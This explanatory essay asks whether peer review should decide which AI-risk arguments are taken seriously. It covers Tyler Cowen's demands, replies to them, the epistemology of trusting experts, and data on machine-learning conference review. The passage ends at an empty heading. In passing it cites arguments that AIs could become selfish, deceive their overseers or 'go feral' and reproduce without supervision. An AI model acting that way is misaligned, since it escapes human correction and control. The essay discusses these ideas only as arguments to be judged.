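# Whether academic publication should be the criterion for taking an argument about AI seriously

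## Who says arguments about AI must be peer reviewed, and why?

Many of the best-known arguments about artificial intelligence first appeared outside academic journals, as blog posts, self-published reports, open letters or preprints (papers that researchers make public before, or without, a journal's approval). This is especially true of arguments that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People disagree about whether publishing this way should count against an argument. One camp holds that a serious argument should go through peer review, in which independent specialists chosen by an editor assess a manuscript, and that readers should give it little weight until then. The other camp answers that open criticism online does the same job, or that journals are the wrong place for the subject. The most prominent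 member of the first camp is Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution and hosts an interview podcast.

Cowen set out his reasons in the 2025 year-end episode of Conversations with Tyler. A listener who found it depressing to watch Cowen and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz talk past each other had asked what would make the dialogue about AI risk more productive. Cowen replied that people more worried than he is should go through peer review and develop a literature, a body of papers that cite, test and correct one another. As far as he could tell, they had refused to do so for years. His producer, Jeff Holmes, objected that the debate moves fast and mostly happens in essays and on social media, and asked why one side should have to adopt the slower, traditional form. Cowen said they should do both, and had already done the online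 part. He also didn't accept that time was short, because he guessed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of the danger, had been making the case for 15 to 20 years.

Cowen wants a deliberate exchange about whether an argument succeeds, among referees who go through it very carefully. He contrasted them with "weird blog commentators". Over many papers, a literature can also show which questions the conclusion depends on and which hardly matter, which no single referee's report can do. Cowen saw some truth in the economist Bryan Caplan's maxim that one should trust literatures and not individual papers, so he is not claiming that one journal's acceptance of one paper settles much.

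Cowen's main example was climate science, where he said years of refereed work had sorted the strong claims from the weak ones. In his account, many different sources supported the case for warming, while the claim that the costs of warming are going up came out much weaker. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, another free-market economist, has a lower opinion of part of that record. In the Cato Institute podcast transcript *AI Must We Act Now*, he called the research on climate change's economic effects "extraordinarily low quality", because it is very hard to know what will happen in a hundred years. The two may not disagree much, since Cowen also thinks the claim about costs is weaker. But the example then supports Cowen's argument less than he suggests. Forecasting what very capable AI will do to the world is more like estimating climate damage a century out than recording temperatures,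 and if Cochrane is right, a great deal of refereed work on climate damage has produced little knowledge. Cowen could fairly answer that learning which claims are weak is itself a result.

He added that market prices do not support the worriers, and that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in scored tournaments, mostly do not either. In his view, this left the burden of proof on the worriers.

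Holmes then asked what was stopping them. Cowen said he did not understand it. He had told philanthropists that such a project would not cost much and had offered to do some refereeing for free, but he was still waiting for a call. He suspected that some of the key figures do not want that kind of scrutiny, and that their distrust of the method reflects "a kind of insecurity about the arguments". This is the weakest of his reasons, because avoiding journals does not show that an author is afraid of referees. The author may instead expect editors to reject the topic unread, or want to reach officials this month rather than in two years.

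### The earlier demand for a model

Two and a half years earlier, Cowen had asked for a formal model, meaning an argument written as explicit assumptions and equations from which the conclusion follows. He was responding to a preprint that Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, posted in March 2023. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argued that AI systems will evolve by natural selection, and that selection will tend to favour selfish ones. Cowen's response the next month, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), does not mention peer review. He conceded that plenty of his own papers were strings of verbal arguments, but given a claimed probability of doom above 80%, he thought a model would be very useful here, and he named two things it should include.

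One was that people, at least early on, will keep and recommend the AIs that please them. The other was that people can offer AIs what economists call principal-agent contracts, in which a principal who cannot fully observe an agent's effort pays the agent by results. According to the theory of such contracts, an agent who cares only about the average payoff will accept pay that rises and falls fully with results, and will therefore work as hard as the principal could wish. An agent who dislikes risk needs some protection against bad luck, which weakens the incentive, so the agent shirks somewhat. Cowen argued that even shirking AIs would do a fair amount of work under many assumptions, and that if they shirked altogether people might stop investing in them.

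A standard equation from evolutionary biology gives an idea of what such a model could look like. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of all AI systems that belong to type *i*. Then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*),

where *f*ᵢ is the fitness of that type, meaning the rate at which copies of it multiply, and *f̄* is the average fitness across all types. A type spreads when its fitness is above the average. Everything now turns on what determines *f*. The conclusion that Hendrycks drew follows if selfish types have the higher *f*. Cowen's first assumption amounts to letting users set *f*, for a while, by choosing which systems to run, in which case a selfish type spreads only if users like it or fail to notice. Put this way, much of the disagreement comes down to when, if ever, people lose control over which systems get copied. Neither man wrote the equation down, and it proves nothing by itself, but it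 does show where to look.

In May 2023 Cowen widened the demand on EconTalk, the podcast of the economist Russ Roberts. Excerpts appear in a forum post, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*. Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end, and that nobody had produced one in about 20 years. He contrasted this with COVID and climate change, where anyone can inspect the models and test them against data. He invited people worried about AI to join "the discourse of science" by showing their assumptions. He complained that they instead wrote very long pieces online that add argument to argument and raise anxiety.

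Cowen was wrong if he meant that nobody had modelled any part of the story. Ajeya Cotra had already modelled when computing power might suffice for transformative AI (AI able to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did), and Tom Davidson had modelled how fast AI might then automate the rest of the economy. But neither model covers the step Cowen was asking about, in which people die.

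The forum's readers gave him two kinds of answer. One reader asked how anybody, ten million years ago, could have modelled the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, a sloth would have beaten a chimpanzee in a fight, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. Anyone who guessed right would have done it by telling a speculative story about weapons. Another reader built a model in which the alignment of AI systems with human aims rises at first, then drops quickly once their skill at deception exceeds human oversight. The reader sent it to Cowen and reported that they both thought it was cool but not actual evidence. That seems right, because the simulation's author chose the curves. It also means that equations alone would not satisfy Cowen. He wanted equations that data could contradict,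 and the sloth example is a serious objection to asking for that when the event has not happened before.

### Peer review, a model and a literature are separate things

Cowen tends to ask for all of these together. In Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), he wrote that he had for years been urging "traditional peer review and formal modeling" on people who talk of AI doom. He took a blogger's critique of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, as vindication. Yet the forecast the blogger criticized was a formal model, with equations and published simulation code, though it had not been peer reviewed.

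An opposite case is *The Selfish Machine*, in which the philosopher Simon Friederich and a co-author answer the Hendrycks preprint. The co-author notes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the journal *Philosophical Studies* published the paper. Using concepts from evolutionary theory such as domestication, the two argue it is not clear that even a ruthless market would favour selfish AI systems, because people plan and select them intelligently. They concede to Hendrycks that AIs could be a grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing on their own without human supervision. They thus reach the question of who sets *f* by arguing in prose.

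The same exchange shows how loosely connected a literature can be. It began with a preprint, which its author had revised three times by July 2023, and continued with a blog post by Cowen, a journal article, and a magazine essay for general readers. Referees reviewed only one of these pieces, but the exchange still did some of what Cowen says literatures do, since it brought out the assumption that matters most. A refereed paper that nobody answered would do less of this.

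Cowen still cares what form an argument takes. Holmes asked him whether an AI service that writes referee-style comments would be a step in the right direction. Cowen had not used the one they had in mind, but he strongly suspected that it would be, though the author would probably need to start from a proper research paper. He said in Conversations with Tyler that comments on a blog post were interesting but not what he was asking for.

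### How peer review works, and who checks everything else

An author submits a manuscript to one journal at a time. An editor reads or skims it and may reject it immediately, which academics call a desk rejection. Otherwise, the editor asks specialists, commonly two or three, for written reports. These referees usually stay anonymous to the author, and under double-blind review the journal also hides the author's name from them. They judge whether the methods are sound, whether the conclusions follow, and whether the work is new and important enough for that journal. The editor weighs the reports, can overrule them, and accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. An author asked for changes answers the referees point by point, and the paper often goes back to them for another round. The process takes months, and in economics it can take years. After a rejection, the author can submit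 the paper to another journal.

Referees check a paper before publication, and the author does not choose them. Cowen is asking for these two features, which a comment section cannot supply. But referees mostly judge the paper as written and seldom rerun its calculations. They judge its importance and its fit with the journal as well as its correctness, so a rejection does not necessarily mean that anyone found a mistake.

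Other kinds of publication get other kinds of checking, or none:

| Kind of publication | Who checks it before it appears | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Referees whom an editor picks | Soundness, novelty and importance, often over several rounds |
| Conference paper, the main form in computer science | Several reviewers working to a fixed timetable | Much the same, but usually in a single round with a short reply from the author |
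| Working paper, the economists' form of preprint | Colleagues and seminar audiences whom the author consults | Whatever they choose to raise; the author decides when to circulate it |
| Preprint on a server such as arXiv | Moderators | Whether it is on topic and scholarly in form, not whether it is right |
| Laboratory report | The company's own staff, sometimes with outside testers whom it invites | What the company decides to test and disclose |
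| Informal essay (blog post, newsletter, self-published report) | The author, and any friends the author asks | Anything or nothing |

The same text can move through several rows. Economists often circulate a working paper for years before a journal publishes it, and the argument may barely change in that time, so a paper may lack peer review because it is new rather than because it is weak. A work in any row can also receive public criticism, which is open scrutiny by anyone who chooses to examine it.

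### Reading, believing and acting

"Taking an argument seriously" can mean reading it, believing it or acting on it, and a standard that makes sense for one can be silly for another.

Cowen does not require peer review before he reads an argument. He read the Hendrycks preprint closely enough to complain about particular pages. He does not always require it before he believes an argument, either, since he called the blog post critiquing *AI 2027* "excellent". A reader with an hour to spare and hundreds of essays to choose from may still use the place of publication to decide what to read, but that filter is no longer needed once someone has read the argument.

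Whether to act on an argument depends on the stakes as well as on how likely the argument is to be right. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise happens with probability *p*. On average, the precaution is worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, any probability above 0.1% is enough, so a person can sensibly act on an argument that is probably wrong, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down. But an argument that describes a large enough loss will pass this test with almost any *p* its author chooses. Fire insurers have records of fires, but there are no such records for AI, so it is reasonable to ask where the number came from. Cowen did so when he asked Hendrycks how robust and validated a model must be before a well-known figure announces a risk above 80%.

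Cowen seems to care most about policy. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he reposted the episode description, which has him arguing that the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. A few weeks after that interview, the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence warning about extinction, signed by many AI executives and engineers. In *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, Cowen suggested that the warning was a publicity stunt that might backfire. In 2026, however, he joined hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures in signing an open statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, that it could bring both riches and large-scale job displacement, and that economists and policymakers must act now to understand the effects and build "guardrails". Cochrane, in the Cato Institute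 transcript, was a little embarrassed for the economists who signed, because nobody had identified the market failure that would justify steering the technology. Open statements, like blog posts, are not refereed. Cowen's conduct is easiest to defend if the standard of proof rises with the size of the claim and the burden of acting on it, since studying AI more would burden the public less than stopping it. But that standard does not depend on where the claim is published.

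### The main replies

Mowshowitz (2025) answered Cowen's post on *AI 2027* directly in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He wrote of the online critique, "This is the peer! This is the review!", and called traditional peer review completely broken here. He added that decisions will not wait for models that meet a physicist's standards, so people should share their probabilities and reasons now. Others say that journals reject work on the subject, or that peer-reviewed papers on it already exist and Cowen has overlooked them. On markets, Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, points out that people who fear AI also expect it to be enormously powerful, so their investment advice has mostly been to buy. Past Speaks' *LLMs are Why Everyone Is Arguing About Tyler Cowen Right Now* reports a complaint that Cowen's prestige lets him shape debate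 on a large scale while escaping peer review. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen is imagining that AI will kill the research papers* (2026) recounts that by May 2026 he was speculating that AI would leave the research paper with no single canonical version, which would make it hard to say what the referees had approved.

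## When should the place of publication change what you believe?

Most people who hear that AI might kill everyone, or might make the economy grow several times faster, cannot check the reasoning. They don't know enough about how engineers train these systems, or about the economics of growth, to see where an argument goes wrong, and they won't spend years learning. They still have to decide whom to believe, which philosophers call the novice and expert problem. A novice can find out in a minute where an argument appeared, and few other clues are as easy to get.

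### Readers who cannot check the argument

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person can rationally believe a claim without having any evidence for it, if they have good reason to think somebody else has the evidence. His main example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. If papers like that contain knowledge, even experts know a great deal only because they trust one another.

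Hardwig concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A layperson's objection may be devastating, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is. So the layperson should put the objection to the expert and accept the answer, even if the objection still looks good afterwards. Hardwig added that a chain of people who trust each other has to end with someone who has looked at the evidence. Journal referees seldom rerun an author's calculations, so a reader who trusts the journal may really be trusting the author.

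Hardwig had little to offer when experts disagree, as they do about the dangers of AI. He thought a layperson should then suspend belief or, if that is impossible, admit to choosing on some non-rational basis. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was more hopeful. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two apparent experts who contradict each other:

- the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's;
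- whether other experts agree with them;
- what people who assess experts think of them, including the institutions that award degrees;
- their interests and biases;
- their past records of being right.

Goldman treated peer review as a way to bring in other experts' opinions. Acceptance by a journal means that an editor and a few more specialists thought the paper was good enough to publish.

The arguments themselves are harder for a novice to use, because many of their premises are what Goldman called esoteric, meaning that outsiders to the field cannot tell whether they are true. But a novice can still follow the debate, and if one expert answers every point while the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warned against giving much credit for quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters can produce those without knowing more. Online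 disputes have an advantage here because anyone can see whether a blogger answered a critic, whereas journals usually keep referees' reports private.

Goldman also worked out when a second opinion adds anything to the first. Let *H* be a claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two experts' each believing it. On learning *X*, a person should multiply the odds on *H* by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

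P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*).

On learning *Y* as well, the person should multiply again by

P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*).

If the second expert believes whatever the first one believes, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, and the second opinion adds no evidence. The same is true if the second expert agrees with the first 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as that rate is the same whether *H* is true or false. Agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that the second expert would have been less likely to agree if the first had been wrong.

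Approval from a referee who would pass any competent-looking paper from a friendly school of thought is no evidence that the paper is right, however eminent the referee. The same is true of upvotes from a thousand forum readers who admire an essay's author. Peer review has an advantage here because an editor, not the author, chooses the referees. How often referees catch mistakes is an empirical question.

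Publication also does not remove bias. Goldman cited research on published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. A novice can at least look up who paid for a study, but a bias shared by a whole field is much harder to see from outside. Goldman noted, for example, that a research community might habitually overstate its evidence to attract funding. He thought experts' track records were perhaps the best evidence of all, though novices can only occasionally get them.

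Cowen could find more support in Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), which explains how people with a high school education and a search engine can judge whether a scientist has the relevant expertise, is honest, and responds to the evidence and arguments that others raise. Anderson ranked expertise in eight levels, from laypeople to the leaders of a field, and said that people's testimony should carry much more weight once they reach the level of scientists who regularly publish in the field's refereed journals. Her signs of irresponsibility include failing to submit research to such journals and taking ideas to the press or to politicians before making the case to experts. Many warnings about AI would show both signs.

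Anderson applied her criteria to climate change. She cited a survey of the refereed literature in which 75% of papers stated or assumed that humans are changing the climate, 25% took no position, and none rejected the idea. She inferred that the dissenters were either unwilling to submit their views to their peers or unable to get them past review. Cowen's suspicion about people who worry about AI follows the same reasoning.

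The inference is stronger in Anderson's case. A climate scientist with a dissenting result had obvious journals to send it to, so it was odd not to send it. People disagree about whether the same is true of an argument about AI catastrophe. Her ladder also requires an established field. If journals have printed little on a subject, hardly anyone can reach the upper levels, whichever side they are on. Another of her signs of irresponsibility is repeating a claim after someone has publicly refuted it, without answering the refutation. This test has nothing to do with journals, and it applies to professors as well as bloggers. She imagined an evolution denier who says there are no transitional fossils, hears a paleontologist list the ancestors of the whale, and then repeats the claim.

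### Readers who can check it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose long campaign of warnings Cowen had in mind, wrote a well-known case for ignoring credentials. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), he imagined a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. With nothing else to go on, a sensible listener believes the geologist. If both then give full and equally good technical arguments, and the listener checks their references and finds that they hold, the geologist has at best a minor advantage. But someone who already knows all about the speakers' credentials still has a lot to learn from their arguments.

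Yudkowsky explained the difference with conditional independence, where one fact stops being informative about another once a third is known. In his example, a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs, the sidewalk has a 90% chance of being slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night. Night makes the sidewalk slippery only through the sprinkler, so knowing whether the sprinkler is on "screens off" the night.

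Yudkowsky thought that truth, arguments and expert opinion are connected in a similar chain:

truth → argument → expert opinion.

If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who see those arguments tend to come round. Someone who knows the argument completely therefore has nothing more to learn from the experts:

P(truth | argument, expert opinion) = P(truth | argument).

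This becomes an objection to Cowen if we replace expert opinion with a journal's acceptance. A reader who has checked every step of an argument no longer needs the referees' verdict.

The equation holds only if the reader knows everything relevant about the argument, and Yudkowsky said that people can never completely stop relying on authority. A good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence that the argument leaves out. Judging a single step may also take intuitions from thirty years in a field. Yudkowsky thought people should believe E. T. Jaynes, an authority on probability theory, slightly more readily than him when both make the same statement about probability. Authors also sometimes keep their data private, so readers can check only part of the argument.

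Readers also misjudge how well they can check an argument. A commenter on the essay pointed out that authors rarely give a full technical case and often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people who can partly evaluate an argument usually defer too much. Seventeen years later, another commenter thought many people now deferred too little. Popular cranks are good at debating, their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical points, and a partial check can easily miss the one flaw that ruins an argument.

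How much publication matters to someone who has read an argument therefore depends on the kind of argument. A mathematical proof that a computer has verified comes close to meeting Yudkowsky's condition. An essay about how future AI systems will behave is far from meeting it, because many of its steps are judgments about training methods, institutions and human nature that no reader can fully check.

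The blogger Scott Alexander went further in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), a repost of an older essay. When he was young, he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, then the rebuttals to those, and so on for several more rounds. He finally stopped going back and forth when he read other cranks. They all seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, couldn't have been a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would believe the archaeology professors.

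Alexander's probabilistic reasoning is correct. If false arguments in some field sound as convincing to a person as true ones, the likelihood ratio of "this convinced me" is 1, and the person's beliefs should stay the same. A reader who finds no fault in an argument in such a field still has good reason to want a specialist's verdict. This may also explain why the worriers' long online pieces did not persuade Cowen.

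Under Alexander's policy, a reader ignores the argument without deciding that its conclusion is false. The policy works best where there are professors to defer to, as there are for the Bronze Age. Alexander acknowledged that only people who never learn this kind of helplessness can discover that something basic is wrong. He said he trusts his own reasoning in most cases outside "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". A reader unsure whether AI is such a field could copy his experiment and read the most persuasive essays for several incompatible conclusions. If each essay is convincing while the reader is reading it, the reader should not put much weight on being convinced.

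### What a missing publication is worth

A calculation with illustrative figures shows how much a reader can infer from whether an argument was published. Suppose a reader who has not examined an argument gives it a 20% chance of being sound. Suppose also that every author submits to a journal, and that journals publish 30% of sound arguments and 10% of unsound ones.

Out of 1,000 arguments like this, 200 are sound. Journals publish 60 of the sound ones and 80 of the unsound ones, so 60 of the 140 published arguments are sound. Learning that a journal published the argument should raise the reader's confidence that it is sound from 20% to about 43%. Of the 860 unpublished arguments, 140 are sound, so learning that no journal published it should lower that confidence only to about 16%.

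A sound argument is three times as likely to be published as an unsound one, and 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, times as likely to go unpublished. Non-publication is only weak evidence against an argument because most arguments of both kinds go unpublished.

That calculation assumed that everyone submits. Suppose instead that only a tenth of authors submit, and that whether they do is unrelated to whether they are right. Journals then publish 6 sound arguments and 8 unsound ones. Publication still raises the reader's belief to 43%, but its absence barely lowers it, to 19.7%. The result is the same if everyone submits and editors reject nine papers in ten unread because they dislike the subject.

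Cowen suspects that the leading worriers are insecure about their arguments. This suggests a different case, in which authors with sound arguments are more willing to submit. If half of them submit, and a tenth of authors with unsound arguments do, journals publish 30 sound arguments and 8 unsound ones. Learning that an argument is unpublished then lowers the reader's belief that it is sound to 17.7%.

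Conversely, the people with the best arguments might be busy at AI companies or indifferent to academic credit, while people with weak arguments might want a journal's endorsement. The table adds this possibility and the case in which the reader knows the author never submitted the argument.

| Who submits | Chance the argument is sound if published | If unpublished | If the author never submitted it |
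|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 43% | 16.3% | Does not arise |
| A tenth of authors, whether their arguments are sound or not | 43% | 19.7% | 20% |
| Half of authors with sound arguments, a tenth of the others | 79% | 17.7% | 12.2% |
| A tenth of authors with sound arguments, half of the others | 13% | 20.3% | 31% |

The last column matters because Cowen says the worriers have refused to submit papers, not just that the papers are missing. If he is right about the refusal and the reason for it, belief should fall from 20% to about 12%. That drop is meaningful but far too small to justify ignoring the argument, and a person who would take a precaution at 20% will often still want to take it at 12%.

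Cowen's assumption also implies that a journal's rejection should raise a reader's confidence in a worrier's argument. If authors with sound arguments are five times as willing to submit, then submitting is itself evidence that an argument is sound. Journals would reject 70 of the sound arguments and 72 of the unsound ones, so a rejected argument would have a 49% chance of being sound, up from the 20% the reader started with. People who find that absurd probably don't believe that willingness to submit depends so heavily on being right.

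To choose among the rows, a reader would have to know how many of these authors ever submitted anything. Outsiders mostly can't tell, since journals do not usually announce what they reject. Knowing why the other authors did not submit would also help. An author who regularly publishes refereed papers on other subjects but keeps the argument about AI away from referees looks more evasive than one who has never written for a journal. The age of the argument also matters, since journals are slow. The reader would also need to know whether editors send papers on this subject to referees, and how well those referees tell good papers from bad ones.

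Cowen's offer to do some refereeing for free suggests a better test than guessing at motives. A funder could promise named authors a fast, competent review by specialists they had not chosen, without needing a journal editor's approval. That would remove two innocent reasons for not submitting to journals, delay and editors' dislike of the subject. If the authors still declined, Cowen's explanation would look much more likely. The philanthropists' silence so far is no evidence of how the authors would respond.

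All these percentages are for a reader who knows only whether and where the argument was published. Someone who has also read it carefully should usually adjust their belief less, and how much less depends on whether referees look for flaws that this reader would miss. The percentages also apply to the argument and not its conclusion, since AI could be dangerous even if a particular argument for that is bad.

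### Trusting literatures rather than papers

Under Bryan Caplan's maxim about trusting literatures, the standard is a whole body of work rather than one journal's decision. In *Bryan Caplan on Learning Across Disciplines* (2018), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, he told Tyler Cowen that no single paper in social science should fundamentally change a reasonable person's mind. He said people learn by assembling many kinds of evidence from a vast empirical literature "and then muddling through". Cowen later said on the same podcast that a literature contains a "spontaneous order sort of wisdom", meaning knowledge that builds up without anyone planning it, and that writing about AI risk sorely lacks this.

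Goldman's rule about second opinions shows why this is good advice and when it fails. Suppose a refereed paper is three times as likely to report a result if the result is right as if it is wrong. A reader who starts at 20% confidence should move to 43% after one such paper. After five papers with no shared source of error, the odds have grown by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, and the reader should be about 98% sure. But if all five rely on the same measurement, so that if one is wrong they all are, the reader should stay at 43%.

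Caplan gave Cowen a good example of the second situation. Economists have written thousands of papers on how much education raises earnings, but by Caplan's count only about seven account for the chance that a student will drop out. He estimated that doing so would lower the return to high school by about 30% and the return to college by 40% or even 50%. He attributed the omission partly to how the data record schooling, as years successfully completed, and partly to a general bias in favour of education among the economists who study it. Referees come from the same field and probably share its habits, so more refereed papers would not necessarily have helped.

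Cowen's view has some support even here. Caplan could find the gap because the papers stated their methods and used comparable measures. It would be much harder to show that thousands of blog posts had all neglected the same factor. The objection also applies to the people Cowen criticizes. Writers on AI risk who met on the same few forums and learned the subject from the same early essays may agree for reasons that have little to do with whether they are right.

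Still, Caplan's advice doesn't transfer easily to AI. He was talking about empirical social science, where many researchers can measure something that has already happened many times. AI researchers can test assumptions against evidence from existing systems, but they can't collect independent measurements of what happens when a civilization builds very capable AI, because they have no past cases to study.

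Caplan does not rely only on published work, either. When he has a solid draft of a book, he emails all the living authors he has cited and asks them to look at the whole manuscript or the pages about their own research. About 15% agree to read something. He worries about what he calls the autodidact's curse, where someone has read a great deal about a subject but never talked to experts, who know many things they never write down.

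### Judging an argument by where it came from

Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on where it appears. Cowen's demand might therefore seem fallacious.

A novice can reasonably prefer a refereed paper to a blog post, because the novice has no better evidence of an argument's quality than where it came from. Hardwig made a related observation about personal attacks. It is often reasonable for a layperson to dismiss an expert as biased or dishonest, because the layperson has to take the expert's word. The same accusation matters much less between two specialists, who can test each other's arguments directly. Similarly, "this has not been through peer review" can be a sensible objection from a layperson but a poor one from a specialist who has read the argument and could point to the mistake.

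Cowen is not a machine learning researcher, so it is reasonable for him to want one to examine claims about what training does to an AI system. But he knows a great deal about incentives, contracts and markets, so he can do better than ask for referees on those parts of the argument. He can assess them himself, as he did when he applied principal-agent theory to Hendrycks's preprint.

People can also apply a reasonable standard unfairly. Alexander called this an isolated demand for rigor in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), which opens with a story from the philosopher John Perry. Heraclitus held that nobody can step in the same river twice. If someone tried to take an ox he had bought, arguing that it had changed since then and was no longer the animal he paid for, Perry expected Heraclitus to quickly come up with a weaker notion of identity that let him keep it. Strict standards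 of identity are fine, but it is wrong to apply them only to other people's property.

Cowen is vulnerable to this complaint. His replies to people worried about AI were unrefereed, and so was the critique of *AI 2027* that he praised. If an unrefereed essay can show that a forecast is badly built, another could in principle show that a technology is dangerous.

He could argue that people who want governments to restrict a technology should have to prove more than people who don't. But he would have to justify that, because a company that releases a powerful system also imposes something on everyone else, and its belief that the system is safe enough may not have been peer reviewed either. The worriers can be just as selective, for instance by citing a journal article when it supports them and calling peer review broken when it doesn't.

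One way to avoid this is to choose a standard before checking which side it favours. A reader who ignores unrefereed predictions that AI will end in disaster should also ignore unrefereed assurances that it will turn out fine. That reader may end up with no firm opinion, which is what Anderson recommends to laypeople until the experts reach a consensus.

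## How well does peer review separate sound work from unsound?

The calculations above assumed that journals publish 30% of sound arguments and 10% of unsound ones. Nobody has measured those rates, because that would require a way to tell which papers are sound without asking referees. Researchers have instead given the same papers to two groups of referees, tracked what happened to rejected papers, planted mistakes to see whether referees notice them, and swapped the name on the title page. Most of this work comes from machine learning and medicine.

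### Two committees, the same papers

The best evidence on whether referees agree comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, whose organizers have twice had two committees judge the same submissions independently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, and 166 of those completed review by both committees. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%). That rate was close to the guesses Cortes (25%) and Lawrence (20%) had made, and to the median guess of about 30% on a public forecasting site. The community was more upset to learn that each committee would have rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

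*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment with 882 papers. The committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected, or authors withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected, or authors withdrew | 96 | 580 |

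The committees split over 203 papers, or 23.0%. It may seem odd that they could agree on more than three quarters of the papers and still disagree about half of the accepted ones, but most of the agreement was about papers that neither wanted. Let *a* be the average acceptance rate and *d* the share of papers on which the committees split. Exactly one committee accepts each split paper, so on average a committee accepts *d*/2 of all submissions against the other's judgment. As a share of everything it accepts, that is

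(*d*/2) / *a* = 11.5% / 22.7% ≈ 50.6%.

If two committees each accepted 22.7% of papers by lottery, they would disagree on 35.1% of all papers, and each would reject 77.3% of the papers the other accepted. Both rates were about a third lower for the real committees. Rejections were more consistent than acceptances, since the other committee would have accepted only 14.9% of the papers that one rejected.

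The 2014 figure of one half rested on fewer than 50 acceptances per committee. Cortes and Lawrence thought a second committee might confirm anywhere from 38% to a little over 60% of acceptances. The 2021 result makes the figure of one half much more reliable. The overall rate of disagreement depends more on how one counts withdrawn papers. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing their first reviews, and the 23% figure counts each withdrawal as agreement. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remainder.

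Peer review may still give useful information when a second committee confirms only half of the first one's choices. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of submissions are good in whatever sense the committees share, and that the committees judge independently. The 2021 counts then fit a process that accepts 72% of the good papers and 10% of the rest. A good paper would be about seven times as likely to be accepted as another paper, compared with three times in the earlier calculations, and about 63% of accepted papers would be good. Other assumptions about the share of good submissions fit the counts equally well. The larger problem is that "good" here means whatever both committees would like, which includes importance and fashion as well as soundness.

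Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the people who had overseen the split papers about the disagreements, and got feedback on 99 of them. In 48% of the responses the paper was borderline, in 45% the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. In some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. These cases are the most worrying for anyone who treats acceptance as a check on correctness. The survey doesn't show how common they were, but the chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw.

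The two committees also disagreed about which papers to highlight at the conference. One picked 29 and the other 25, with only three in common. That is slightly more overlap than a lottery would produce, so the fact that a paper was highlighted is little reason to think its argument is sounder.

Both experiments are now several years old. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) analyzed 134,912 public reviews from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Huang estimated how much of each score reflected a view shared by the paper's reviewers, then simulated two committees for every paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over the period, although submissions rose from 489 to 11,663 a year. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the method gave 21.9% when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment, in which the real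 committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers. The method's estimate may be low partly because reviewers discuss a paper before settling on their final scores, which makes them look more like-minded than a fresh set of reviewers would be.

### What happened to the papers they turned down

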